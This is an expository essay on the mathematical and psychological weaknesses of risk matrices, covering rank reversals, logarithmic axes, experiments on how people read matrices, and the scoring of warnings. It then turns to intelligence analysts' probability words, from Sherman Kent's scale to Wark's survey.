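One of Cox's examples, which Krisper repeats, compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, which adds up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. The other leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, the 1993 edition of the military standard, both leaks would arguably count as frequent, but an assessor would call a one-ounce spill negligible and a 10-pound leak marginal or even critical. The small spills then rate medium and the weekly leak high, although the small spills release over five times as much fuel.

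The reversal happens because "frequent" has no upper limit, so it covers both one leak a week and 840, and because the assessor rates the severity of a single spill instead of the total. If the assessor defined each hazard as a week's leakage, the 52.5 pounds could not get a lower severity rating than the 10 pounds. The order therefore depends on how the assessor divides the leakage into events.

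The current edition, 882E, allows larger reversals. Consider three hazards that would cause only financial loss, rated with the dollar limits and example probability ranges in the standard:

| Hazard | Loss | Probability | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 million (catastrophic) | 1 in 500,000 (remote) | Serious | $24 |
| B | $8 million (critical) | 1 in 2,000 (remote) | Medium | $4,000 |
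| C | $80,000 (negligible) | 1 in 200 (occasional) | Low | $400 |

The matrix ranks A highest and C lowest. By expected loss, B ranks highest and A lowest, even though the matrix rates A two levels above C. A program manager could accept B without a more senior official, but A, whose expected loss is 167 times smaller, would go to one. The main cause is that "remote" covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, with A near the bottom and B near the top.

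Under these dollar limits and probability ranges, the same matrix still satisfies weak consistency, because every high risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and every low risk has one below $1,000. Its errors all involve the two ratings in between, where a program manager's authority to accept a risk ends.

### Thirty papers from the petroleum industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for these errors in published engineering work. They searched a database of petroleum papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527. They kept the 407 published in 2000 or later, of which 68 recommended matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30.

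Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose 30 papers that promoted matrices, and all 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a yellow cell in the matrix could contain a larger expected loss than the red cells. Because of how the papers were chosen, the sample is weaker evidence of how common such errors are across the industry.

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in an industry magazine, illustrates range compression with a matrix for drilling hazards that puts every loss above $20 million in its top category. The matrix would treat a $20 million loss like one of $50 billion, which is 2,500 times as large and roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Krisper makes the general point that a matrix clumps the highest risks together in its top class, so it is least able to distinguish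 between the most serious hazards.

A top loss category with no upper limit can also cause reversals. On the same drilling matrix, a 45 per cent chance of losing $25 million is red, with an expected loss of $11.25 million. A 5 per cent chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million. That gap is small, but a 5 per cent chance of losing $50 billion would also be yellow, with an expected loss of $2.5 billion.

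#### Rankings that flip with the direction of scoring

Some organisations number their categories upwards, so that a high score means a serious risk. Others number them downwards, so that category 1 is the worst. Five of the 30 papers did the latter. The choice looks harmless, but it can change the ranking when assessors multiply the numbers. Thomas and colleagues show this with three possible results of losing fluid while drilling a well. The expected losses here use the middle of each range, with $50 million for a blowout, the figure they assume in a related test:

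| Outcome | Probability | Expected loss | Upward score | Downward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe losses of drilling fluid | 40% | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Problems controlling the well | 10% | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

A blowout is the last priority with upward scores and the first with downward scores. The order from the upward scores happens to be the exact reverse of the order by expected loss.

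Reversing the numbering on a six-point scale changes upward ranks p and c to 7 − p and 7 − c. Their product becomes 49 − 7(p + c) + pc, which depends on the sum of the original ranks as well as their product. Well-control problems and a blowout both have upward ranks that add up to 8. Upward multiplication ranks the more balanced pair, 3 and 5, above 2 and 6, but downward multiplication reverses that order because a smaller product then means a higher priority. If the assessors added the ranks instead, the direction of the numbering would not affect the order, because every sum s would become 14 − s.

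#### Category bounds that change the ranking

Thomas and colleagues also tested what happens when the boundaries between probability categories move. They kept the lowest category at 1 per cent or less and set each later boundary at a fixed multiple of the one before. They varied the multiple and kept the consequence categories the same.

With upward scores and a multiple of 2.15, the category boundaries fall at 1, 2.15, 4.6, 9.9 and 21 per cent, and well-control problems rank first. Someone choosing the categories would have no reason to prefer 2.15 to 2.25, but a multiple of 2.25 changes the ranking. The boundaries move to 1, 2.25, 5.1, 11.4 and 26 per cent, so the 10 per cent chance of well-control problems and the 5 per cent chance of a blowout each drop a category. Severe fluid losses then rank first and a blowout ranks last.

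Moving the consequence boundaries also changed the ranking when the scores ran downwards, but not when they ran upwards. Some instability is understandable because the hazards in this example are close in expected loss, and two of them are almost equal. The instability is serious because a blowout can rank last despite having twice the expected loss of either alternative.

#### The lie factor

The "lie factor" originally measured how far a graphic exaggerates or understates the numbers behind it. Thomas and colleagues adapted it to compare the proportional change in a quantity between categories with the proportional change in the score. In the drilling matrix, the middle of consequence category 3 is $625,000 and the middle of category 4 is $3 million, an increase of 380 per cent. The score rises from 3 to 4, an increase of 33.3 per cent. Dividing 380 by 33.3 gives a lie factor of 11.4.

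Among the nine papers with a reported figure, the average lie factor on a single axis ranged from 1 to 5,935. The calculations required a cap on the top consequence category, since an unlimited one would make the factor infinite.

A high lie factor does not always mean that a matrix misleads its readers. If every category is ten times as large as the one below it and the ranks run from 1 to 5, the lie factor between neighbouring categories ranges from 9 to 36. But such ranks work as logarithms, and a reader who knows this isn't misled. The criticism holds when readers take a score of 4 to mean twice a score of 2, or when the matrix's steps are uneven. The drilling matrix has uneven steps, because its probability boundaries first rise fivefold, from 1 to 5 per cent, and then double.

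### Is expected loss the right standard?

Calling these rankings reversed assumes that risks should be ranked by expected loss. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, objects that risk also depends on how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes. A company that would survive ten losses of $1 million but not one of $10 million has good reason to rank the single large loss higher, although the total is the same, and a matrix that did so would be right by the company's own standard.

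This objection holds for some reversals but not others. Suppose the army raises each loss to some power before multiplying it by the probability, so that a power above 1 gives large losses extra weight. In the military example, A's loss is 150 times C's, but C is 2,500 times as likely. A would deserve its higher rating if the power were above about 1.56, which is a strong but conceivable aversion to large losses. A would deserve a higher rating than B only if the power were above 13.6, because A's loss is only 1.5 times B's, while B is 250 times as likely. At that power, a loss twice as large would count as more than 12,000 times as bad.

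Wall reports that studies of how people value losses mostly find powers between 0.5 and 0.8. These would give large losses less weight than expected loss does and make A's rating even harder to defend. A public authority might still choose to be more averse to disasters than individuals are.

A matrix can openly give more weight to consequence than to likelihood. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix whose cell scores are weighted sums of the ranks, with a weight of 0.6 for consequence and 0.4 for likelihood. If both axes rose in tenfold steps, these scores would rank risks by probability times loss to the power of 1.5. Wall notes that nobody explains the weights, so a user can't tell whether they reflect a considered aversion to large losses.

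Cox's proof that red cannot touch green holds for any measure of risk that changes smoothly and rises with both probability and severity, not just for expected loss. The equal-risk curves of such a measure slope downwards and cut across the borders of the cells, however much weight it gives to large losses. Under any such measure, a hazard that is both less likely and less severe than another is the smaller risk, and a matrix can't give it the higher rating as long as ratings never fall from left to right or from bottom to top.

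### Real hazards and the replies of defenders

Cox's error rates also depend on how hazards are distributed, which is an empirical question. Vatanpour and colleagues tested his warning about negative correlation on 12 infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada. They took frequencies from public health reports covering 1987 to 1996 and assigned each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. The frequencies varied so widely that the team used logarithmic scales on both axes.

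The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, the kind of strong negative correlation that Cox had warned about. Yet the matrix did not put any of the 12 real hazards in the wrong order. The two it rated medium, the common viruses Epstein-Barr virus and cytomegalovirus, had the largest calculated risks, at 90 and 40. The ten it rated low had calculated risks from about 0.003 to 3, so range compression was severe. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by generating extra data points from a curve they had fitted to the real ones.

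This is mild evidence in favour of matrices. The sample is small and contains no high risks, and the researchers' own judgements of severity were used for both the matrix and the calculated risks. HIV had a calculated risk of 0.1, 400 times smaller than cytomegalovirus's, because the researchers treated HIV as only 1,000 times more severe. For someone who thought HIV was a million times worse, HIV would be the larger risk, and the matrix's low rating of it would be a mistake.

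Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that health agencies should still use matrices "to inform, but not drive decision-making". Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, similarly argues that matrices promote discussion, give some consistency to priorities and direct attention to the largest risks. He adds that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Thomas and colleagues partly agree, accepting that any method that gets people to discuss risks will help. This defence works where the rating is only a starting point, but is weaker where the rating determines who may accept a risk or which hazards never reach a senior official.

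Julian Talbot also criticises Cox's example for its poor table of consequences and lack of proper likelihood descriptions. Better definitions would help assessors agree on a category, but they would not prevent the errors described here, which occur even when everyone knows each probability and severity exactly. Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, lists a flawed framework among the problems with matrices in the chemical industry, but offers guidelines for designing and using them instead of calling for a ban.

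### What changes on logarithmic axes

The most effective reply to Cox is to use logarithmic axes, where each category is a fixed multiple of the one below. Evenly divided axes suit quantities that vary by a factor of two or three, but accident probabilities can vary by a factor of a million. Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic axes remove some of the limitations of evenly divided ones.

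Take a five-by-five matrix with tenfold categories on both axes, and add the ranks to get a score. The risks in each cell range over a factor of 100. Cells with equal scores cover the same range of expected losses. If two scores differ by one, the ranges overlap by a factor of ten, and if they differ by two or more, the ranges do not overlap at all. If hazards are spread evenly over this logarithmic grid and the two axes are independent, the results for a random pair are:

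| Difference between the scores | Share of all pairs | How often the matrix reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6% | The matrix gives no order |
| 1 | 25.6% | About 4% of the time |
| 2 or more | 60.8% | Never |

The matrix now ranks 61 per cent of pairs with certainty, compared with 12.5 per cent for Cox's two-by-two example, and reverses only about 1 per cent of all pairs. Part of the improvement comes from having more cells. When the matrix reverses two risks, the one with the lower score is less than ten times as large as the other.

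This limit holds however the hazards are distributed, so it also weakens the result about negative correlation. On logarithmic axes, an equal-risk curve is a straight line falling at 45 degrees. If hazards lie exactly on such a line, probability and severity have a perfect negative correlation, but all the hazards have the same expected loss, so the matrix cannot put them in the wrong order. The matrix could still misorder hazards scattered closely around the line more often than not, but the expected losses of the misordered hazards would differ by less than a factor of ten.

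On logarithmic axes, Cox's rule that red can't touch green still holds, because the equal-risk lines still slope downwards. The colour patterns he derived no longer apply, because they depend on cells that reach down to zero, which a logarithmic axis never does. A designer can therefore colour the matrix in diagonal stripes, so that a rare but disastrous accident in the bottom row may be red. But if the lowest likelihood category has no lower limit, such as "under one in a million", every cell in that row contains risks close to zero, and none of them can be red if weak consistency is to hold.

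Range compression remains, as two risks in the same cell can still differ by as much as a factor of 100. Multiplying the ranks instead of adding them would undo most of the gains. Moving a boundary can also still change the order of hazards close to it. In the drilling example, adding the ranks gives all three outcomes a score of 10 when the multiple is 2.15, but severe fluid losses rank above the other two when it is 2.25.

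Logarithmic axes also don't fix a top category that has no upper limit. To separate the $20 million loss from the $50 billion one in tenfold steps, the drilling matrix would need four categories where it now has one. Almost all the steps in the military matrix are tenfold, with the main exception being the "remote" level, which spans a factor of a thousand. Splitting that level into three would put A two levels below B, and a committee could then rate them in the right order.

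## Do people judge risks better with a matrix, and can better design help?

In two randomised experiments, members of the public compared risks about as badly with an ordinary matrix as with a short paragraph of text. Changing the numbers on the axes helped far more than drawing a grid. Fewer studies have looked at the people who fill in matrices. Those studies suggest that assessors often disagree widely about the same hazard, and that clearer labels can only partly fix this disagreement.

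### Two experiments with 2,699 people

Logarithmic axes make a matrix's ratings more reliable, but many people find them hard to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93 per cent correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56 per cent did so with logarithmic axes. Someone reading a matrix may not notice that its axes are logarithmic, because a row labelled 4 looks one step worse than a row labelled 3 even if it stands for five or ten times the probability.

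For their first experiment, Sutherland and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,426 adults that matched the UK population by age and sex. They randomly gave each person an ordinary matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. The likelihood categories came from the UK's National Risk Register and rose roughly fivefold at each step, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent. The impact categories ran from "limited" to "catastrophic". The risks were hypothetical floods called "risk A" and "risk B".

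Most people could read a risk's position on the matrix, with average scores between 6.5 and 6.8 on eight easy questions. The main test had 18 harder questions, such as which of two risks a council had reduced more. Suppose a council's flood defences move flood A from the fourth likelihood category (5–25 per cent) to the third (1–5 per cent), and flood B from the second (0.2–1 per cent) to the first (under 0.2 per cent). Both floods move down one row, but B's likelihood can't have fallen by more than one percentage point, and A's has probably fallen by much more.

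| Presentation | Mean score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 7.60 |
| Square cells | 7.20 |
| "Logarithmic" cells | 7.75 |
| Text | 7.21 |

Only the logarithmic matrix led to significantly higher scores than text, by about half a question. This difference (p = 0.038) would not have been significant after a standard correction for comparing three matrices with the text.

The second experiment had 1,273 new participants and 12 versions of the material. Sutherland and colleagues varied the format (ordinary matrix, logarithmic matrix or text), the labels (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625) and the place where they explained the categories (in a separate legend, or on the axes and in the text itself). They told everyone that each level was five times as great as the one before, so both sets of labels came with the same information. The mean scores out of 18 were:

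| Labels and explanation | Ordinary matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, legend | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, integrated | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, legend | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, integrated | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Across all formats, the new labels raised the mean from 7.61 to 10.39. Some questions were about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which was easier to work out from the new labels. Sutherland and colleagues still found a clear advantage after removing those questions.

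The grid contributed much less. People scored 10.91 with text that had the new labels and a legend, about the same as with the best matrix. They did worse when the explanation was part of the sentences, perhaps because the sentences became long and dense, and this version also left out some of the categories. When Sutherland and colleagues included the easy questions, people scored higher with both kinds of matrix (means of 14.0 and 14.3 out of 24) than with text (12.9). The researchers found no significant difference between ordinary and logarithmic cells in either experiment.

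With the new labels, people were slightly worse at reading off a single risk's likelihood or impact, possibly because the numbers were unfamiliar. More people preferred the old labels (42 per cent) than the new ones (35 per cent), but those who had spent the session with the new labels liked them about as much as the old ones.

Labels like these can also be validly multiplied, provided that each step really is fivefold. The swimming pool's chlorine leak (1 × 625) would then rank well above its loose ceiling panel (5 × 25). But the National Risk Register's impact scale is only ordinal, so a label of 625 on it would imply a ratio that nobody has measured. Sutherland and colleagues accept that such numbers could make a rough assessment look precise, though they consider vague language a greater danger.

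The experiments have limited relevance to professional use. The participants were mostly laypeople, paid a pound or two to answer questions about hypothetical floods for about 23 minutes. In the first experiment, the format made no significant difference for participants who had used matrices before. Each display also showed only one or two risks. A grid could have a larger advantage over text when a safety team compares dozens, as it may do with a matrix. The scores measure only how well people read ratings, because the researchers had already rated every risk and placed it in its cell.

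### Colour

*Which risk should I fix?*, by Sutherland and Protopopescu, summarises further studies by the same Cambridge group, this time with coloured cells. People favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. This is worrying because people who use matrices at work are probably more numerate than average. The summary was written while the colour study was under review and does not give the size of the bias.

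The bias can waste money. Suppose two floods would each cost a town £10 million, and the matrix changes from green to amber at a probability of 5 per cent. For the same price, the town can cut the first flood's probability from 20 to 6 per cent or the second's from 6 to 4 per cent. The first option reduces the expected loss by £1.4 million but leaves that flood amber. The second reduces it by only £200,000 but moves that flood from amber to green.

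Choosing the second option doesn't always mean misreading the matrix. A program manager who pays to move a hazard from serious to medium under the US military standard may understand the risk but want the authority to accept it. Removing the colours would not change this incentive.

Colours can also hide differences between the risks they group together. Leeds University Business School's *Using categories to communicate risk information* (2026) looks at yellow, amber and red warnings, which forecasters can derive from a matrix. In the UK, red warnings always caused concern. With amber, people tended to worry more about a probable event of moderate severity than about an improbable event of high severity. The colour alone doesn't show which of the two to expect.

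In the flood experiments, people chose between reducing a risk's likelihood and reducing its impact, in each case by one category. They slightly preferred to reduce impact, with an average of 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 55 choices in 100. None of the formats changed this preference. It may reflect a reasonable aversion to large losses, in which case a designer has no reason to remove it.

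Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. They also report that the UK government used their matrix with cells of increasing size in its 2020 National Risk Register. In the experiments, though, the shape of the cells had a much weaker effect than the labels.

### The people who fill the matrix in

A clear display helps little if a hazard is in the wrong cell. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people making choices tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Smith (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, looked for similar distortions in matrices from industry and found that likelihood ratings were drawn towards the centre of the scale and consequence ratings were systematically too high.

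Centring would cause range compression even before the matrix adds its own. On a five-point scale with tenfold steps, hazards at ranks 1 and 5 differ by a factor of about 10,000. If assessors rate them 2 and 4, the apparent difference shrinks to a factor of 100. Inflating every hazard's consequences by one severity category may leave their order unchanged, but it pushes more hazards into the top bands, so senior officials have more to review and less reason to take each rating seriously.

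Industry data can't easily prove that assessors are biased, because the true probability of an industrial accident is usually unknown. Kahneman and Tversky's work would predict that likelihood ratings cluster in the middle, but they might also cluster there because companies fix their most probable hazards quickly and never record the most improbable ones.

There is more direct evidence that assessors disagree. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. According to Jensen and colleagues, students used a five-by-five matrix to rate three photographs of public places with unprotected edges, where a fall could kill. Their ratings were neither accurate nor precise. Ball and Watt report that people gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the ratings still varied widely after lengthy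 reflection and learning.

Some disagreement of this kind comes from unclear definitions. Two people rating a cliff path may choose different likelihood categories because one is considering a year of exposure and the other a single visit. They may also disagree about severity if one is thinking of a death and the other of a sprained ankle, which is a much more common result of a fall. An organisation can prevent both misunderstandings by stating the unit of exposure and the outcome to rate.

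Ball and Watt trace the scatter in ratings mainly to differences in worldview and belief, which assessors seldom acknowledge. One person may think that walkers accept the danger of a cliff, and another that the landowner must protect them. Better definitions would do less to resolve this kind of disagreement, because both people are using the rating to express what should be done about the cliff. The students had basic instruction in using the matrix but no specific training in judging likelihood or severity, so experienced engineers working with accident records might well agree more closely.

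Organisations often provide little training or guidance, too. Jensen and colleagues report that Card, Ward and Clarkson reviewed health organisations in the East of England and found weak guidance on evaluating risks, including on how to use a matrix.

### Scoring a matrix against what happened

Assessors could learn from their mistakes if someone compared their ratings with later events. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, propose a way to do this for weather warnings. They start from the UK Met Office's matrix, in which a forecaster sets the warning level by ticking one combination of likelihood and impact. Warning services like the Met Office usually describe impact in words, so two forecasters who agree on every probability could still issue different warnings, and it is hard to tell afterwards which was right. The Met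 Office reviews its warnings subjectively, but Taggart and Wilke report that it does no objective verification.

To fix this, they propose defining each severity category by something measurable, such as the height of a river, and asking for a probability for every category except the lowest. The forecaster marks a cell in each column instead of one cell in the whole matrix. The highest warning level among the marked cells becomes the warning.

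The categories also deliberately overlap: "moderate" means moderate or worse, and "severe" means severe or worse. Suppose they did not overlap and a warning required a probability of at least 10 per cent in one category. A forecast of 11 per cent for moderate rain and zero for anything worse would produce a warning, but a forecast of 9 per cent each for moderate, severe and extreme rain would not, although the total chance of at least moderate rain is 27 per cent. The fuel leaks in Cox's example similarly changed order depending on how the assessor divided up the harm. With overlapping categories, the forecast of 9 per cent each counts as 27 per cent for "moderate or worse" and also produces a warning.

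#### Where the thresholds come from

Taggart and Wilke illustrate their method with a fictitious river town. A miss is a flood without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning without a flood. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, a forecaster who thinks that the probability of a flood is q should warn when the expected cost of staying silent is greater:

q × M > (1 − q) × F, which means q > F / (F + M)

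At 3 metres the river floods a causeway, and the townspeople consider a miss as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for a yellow warning is 50 per cent. At 4 metres the primary school has to close, and they consider a miss three times as bad, so the threshold for an orange warning is 25 per cent. At 6 metres the water cuts off a third of the town, and they consider a miss four times as bad, so the threshold for a red warning is 20 per cent. Anyone who thinks 20 per cent is too high for a red warning can say how much worse they think a miss is than a false alarm. Most matrices don't allow this, because nobody has written down the value judgements behind their ratings.

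#### A worked example

Each threshold then has its own penalty. A false alarm scores the threshold itself, so 0.2 for a threshold of 20 per cent, and a miss scores the remainder, 0.8. A correct forecast scores zero, and lower totals are better. The town also gives the three decisions weights of 1, 3 and 10, because a wrong decision about evacuation matters more than one about detour signs. Suppose four forecasters give these probabilities and the river peaks at 5 metres:

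| Forecaster | Above 3 m | Above 4 m | Above 6 m | Warning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 40% | 10% | Orange | 0 |
| Ben | 90% | 60% | 30% | Red | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |
| Chloe | 70% | 15% | 5% | Yellow | 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 |
| Dev | 30% | 10% | 2% | None | 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.75 |

Ben's penalty is for a false alarm at 6 metres. Chloe missed the flood at 4 metres, and Dev missed it at both 3 and 4 metres. A single flood is weak evidence of who forecasts better, since Ben's 30 per cent may have been a sound estimate. A fair comparison needs their average penalties over many forecasts.

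Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the threshold is t and a forecaster believes the probability is q, forecasting above the threshold has an expected penalty of t × (1 − q), and forecasting below it has one of (1 − t) × q. The first is smaller exactly when q is greater than t, so the forecaster does best by reporting the side of the threshold they believe the probability is on. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property consistent. Under a rule that penalized only misses, a forecaster would do best by always warning.

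Taggart and Wilke tested their scores on a million simulated days of a service that warns of hot weather. These results give every threshold in the matrix equal weight:

| Simulated forecaster | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Knows the season and the current weather pattern, and follows the thresholds | 0.066 |
| Has the same knowledge but warns too readily | 0.069 |
| Has the same knowledge but warns too reluctantly | 0.069 |
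| Knows only the season | 0.188 |
| Knows only the long-run climate, and never warns | 0.418 |

The scores rank the forecasters correctly. Ignoring the thresholds made the score only about 5 per cent worse, while losing the information about the current weather nearly tripled it. The exact size of these effects depends on how Taggart and Wilke built the simulation, but in this case the quality of the estimate mattered far more than how faithfully the forecaster turned it into a category.

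They also applied the method to real forecasts of rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023. For the city of Cairns, one system ran 51 versions of the forecast, and six exceeded the threshold for extreme rain, 415 millimetres in a day. After smoothing, this became a probability of 15 per cent, and the matrix gave an orange warning. The rain gauge recorded 370 millimetres, which was severe but not extreme. A system that produced a single forecast had predicted 57 millimetres, far too little for any warning. All three systems in the comparison mostly missed the heavy rain further up the coast, an error that changing the matrix layout could not have corrected.

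#### Scoring safety ratings

The same rule could work for some industrial hazards. Suppose a water company asks an engineer which of its 200 pumps have at least a 10 per cent chance of failing within a year. The engineer names 40, of which 8 fail, and 4 of the other 160 fail too. The 32 false alarms count 0.1 each and the 4 misses count 0.9 each, for a total penalty of 6.8. Calling every pump safe would have scored 10.8, and calling every pump risky 18.8. The engineer's ratings were therefore informative, and the company could compare their score with a colleague's.

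For rare accidents, the company would wait too long for an answer. A site with 30 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an accident per year, should expect one accident in about 670 years. Until an accident happened, an engineer who carefully rated every hazard below 1 in 10,000 and one who gave the same ratings without looking would both score zero. Scoring can test how well an engineer judges pump failures, but it doesn't show whether that engineer also judges explosions well.

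### What a designer can improve

The best-supported change is to use labels that rise at the same rate as the quantities they represent. Sutherland and colleagues also suggest printing the meaning of each row and column on the matrix, although the evidence for this is weaker. In their second experiment, they replaced ranges such as "1 in 500 to 1 in 100" with "1–5 in 500", because people more often misjudge which of two risks is larger when the denominators differ. Using a common denominator works for floods but becomes awkward when one risk is 1 in 20 and another is 1 in a million.

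To help the people making the ratings, Jensen and colleagues recommend categories in a clear order, descriptions that distinguish each category from its neighbours, and headings that people readily put in the right order. Their survey of people with at least two years' experience related to workplace safety largely confirmed a set of headings from an earlier survey of students. They also repeat Baybutt's advice that a matrix should have only as many levels as its users can tell apart. More categories are needed to reduce range compression, but if assessors can't reliably distinguish five levels of likelihood, giving them ten will mostly add noise.

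A designer can make a risk matrix's axes easier to read and its categories less ambiguous, and can state the value judgements behind the ratings. Redesign can't supply missing accident data, settle a disagreement about who should bear a risk, or separate two hazards that share a cell.

Matrices are popular, but there is little evidence that they improve real decisions. Jensen and colleagues found only four empirical studies of matrices. Two examined how English health organisations manage risk, one was Ball and Watt's test with photographs, and one was the student survey of headings. The Cambridge experiments measured comprehension and hypothetical choices. None of these studies compared the accidents or spending of organisations that used a matrix with those of similar organisations that used another method.

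## Why do intelligence analysts use probability words, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Intelligence agencies mostly state probabilities in words because they fear that a percentage would make a judgement look more exact than the evidence justifies. Coarser words lose more accuracy. When researchers rounded forecasts from a large tournament to the seven bands that US analysts now use, the average error rose by less than 1 per cent. Rounding to two or three bands raised it much more, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

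Researchers can measure this loss of accuracy because many intelligence forecasts are easier to check than safety ratings. They can check a forecast that a president will lose power by June once that date passes, but a factory may run for centuries before it has an accident that an engineer called remote.

### The estimate on Yugoslavia

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint report for the most senior officials in the government, on whether the Soviet Union and its allies would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, describes what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

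A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent.

The board members had edited and approved the text together without noticing that they disagreed. It was their 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing on wording while holding quite different views.

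A similar misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which Cuban exiles backed by the US tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the US military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

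### Five phrases and their odds

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardise the vocabulary. They began by separating judgements that could have odds from those that could not. Suppose an aerial photograph shows a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The length of the runway is a fact. If every aircraft on the field is military, an analyst might be 90 per cent sure that the airfield is military and write "almost certainly". It is harder to judge whether the country will lengthen the runway, because its government may not have decided yet.

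Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important matters where an analyst could say only that something was neither certain nor impossible. He also banned modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct", because they suggest odds without specifying them.

For judgements that could have odds, Kent and Foster first matched 11 phrases with 11 probabilities. They soon decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and that words couldn't convey them anyway. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five levels:

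| Phrase | Central probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

The scheme left a few probabilities without a phrase, such as 15 per cent. Kent didn't follow it exactly himself. He treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the scheme put at 30 per cent, but told readers that it meant about one chance in four.

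Kent also noticed that a word can match the odds and still give the wrong impression. A 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but calling it "improbable" may reassure readers. He advised using a few more words in such cases.

### Poets and mathematicians

Kent's table never became official. He called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds when the evidence doesn't support "probably". Kent called this fudging, but he conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers. Readers who don't know or care that "probable" means 75 per cent don't benefit when a writer chooses the word carefully.

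The chart also faced practical obstacles. Foster left early, and some colleagues laughed at the chart or never looked at it. Writers adopted so many synonyms that a complete chart would no longer have fitted on the inside back cover of a report. It was also hard to tell the director of the CIA that he couldn't use a phrase he had just written into the text.

The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Aerial photo interpreters called an identification "possible" when it was more likely than the alternatives, which was close to Kent's "probable". Military attachés graded their reports from 1 to 6, with "possibly true" in the middle.

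Finally, policymakers seldom accepted that a question had no answer. If analysts said they couldn't estimate the number of Chinese missiles six years ahead, policymakers might reply that the figure was essential and that someone less expert would supply it. Analysts therefore had a reason to offer a phrase that sounded like an estimate even when they had no odds in mind.

### A survey of analysts and policy officers

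Kent's colleague David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The questionnaire listed 41 expressions. For each one, people chose a probability from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, or marked "not applicable". Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 per cent of answers were within 10 points of the most common one. Some of the results were:

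| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% | 70% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

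People largely agreed about words like "probably" but still disagreed about "serious possibility". They also disagreed about "possibly", but the figure for it doesn't show this because Wark recorded the midpoint whenever someone marked a range. Someone who thought the word covered everything from 10 to 90 per cent was therefore counted as 50 per cent, the same as someone who meant even odds.

Only one of the 303 people rejected numbers for every expression, but Wark suspected that many who disliked the idea had not returned the questionnaire. His test for a consensus was also loose, since two people could be 20 points apart and both count as agreeing. Even so, the survey weakens the poets' claim that these words have no numerical meaning. Most analysts already attached numbers to them, and for some words the numbers were similar.

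### The American and British scales

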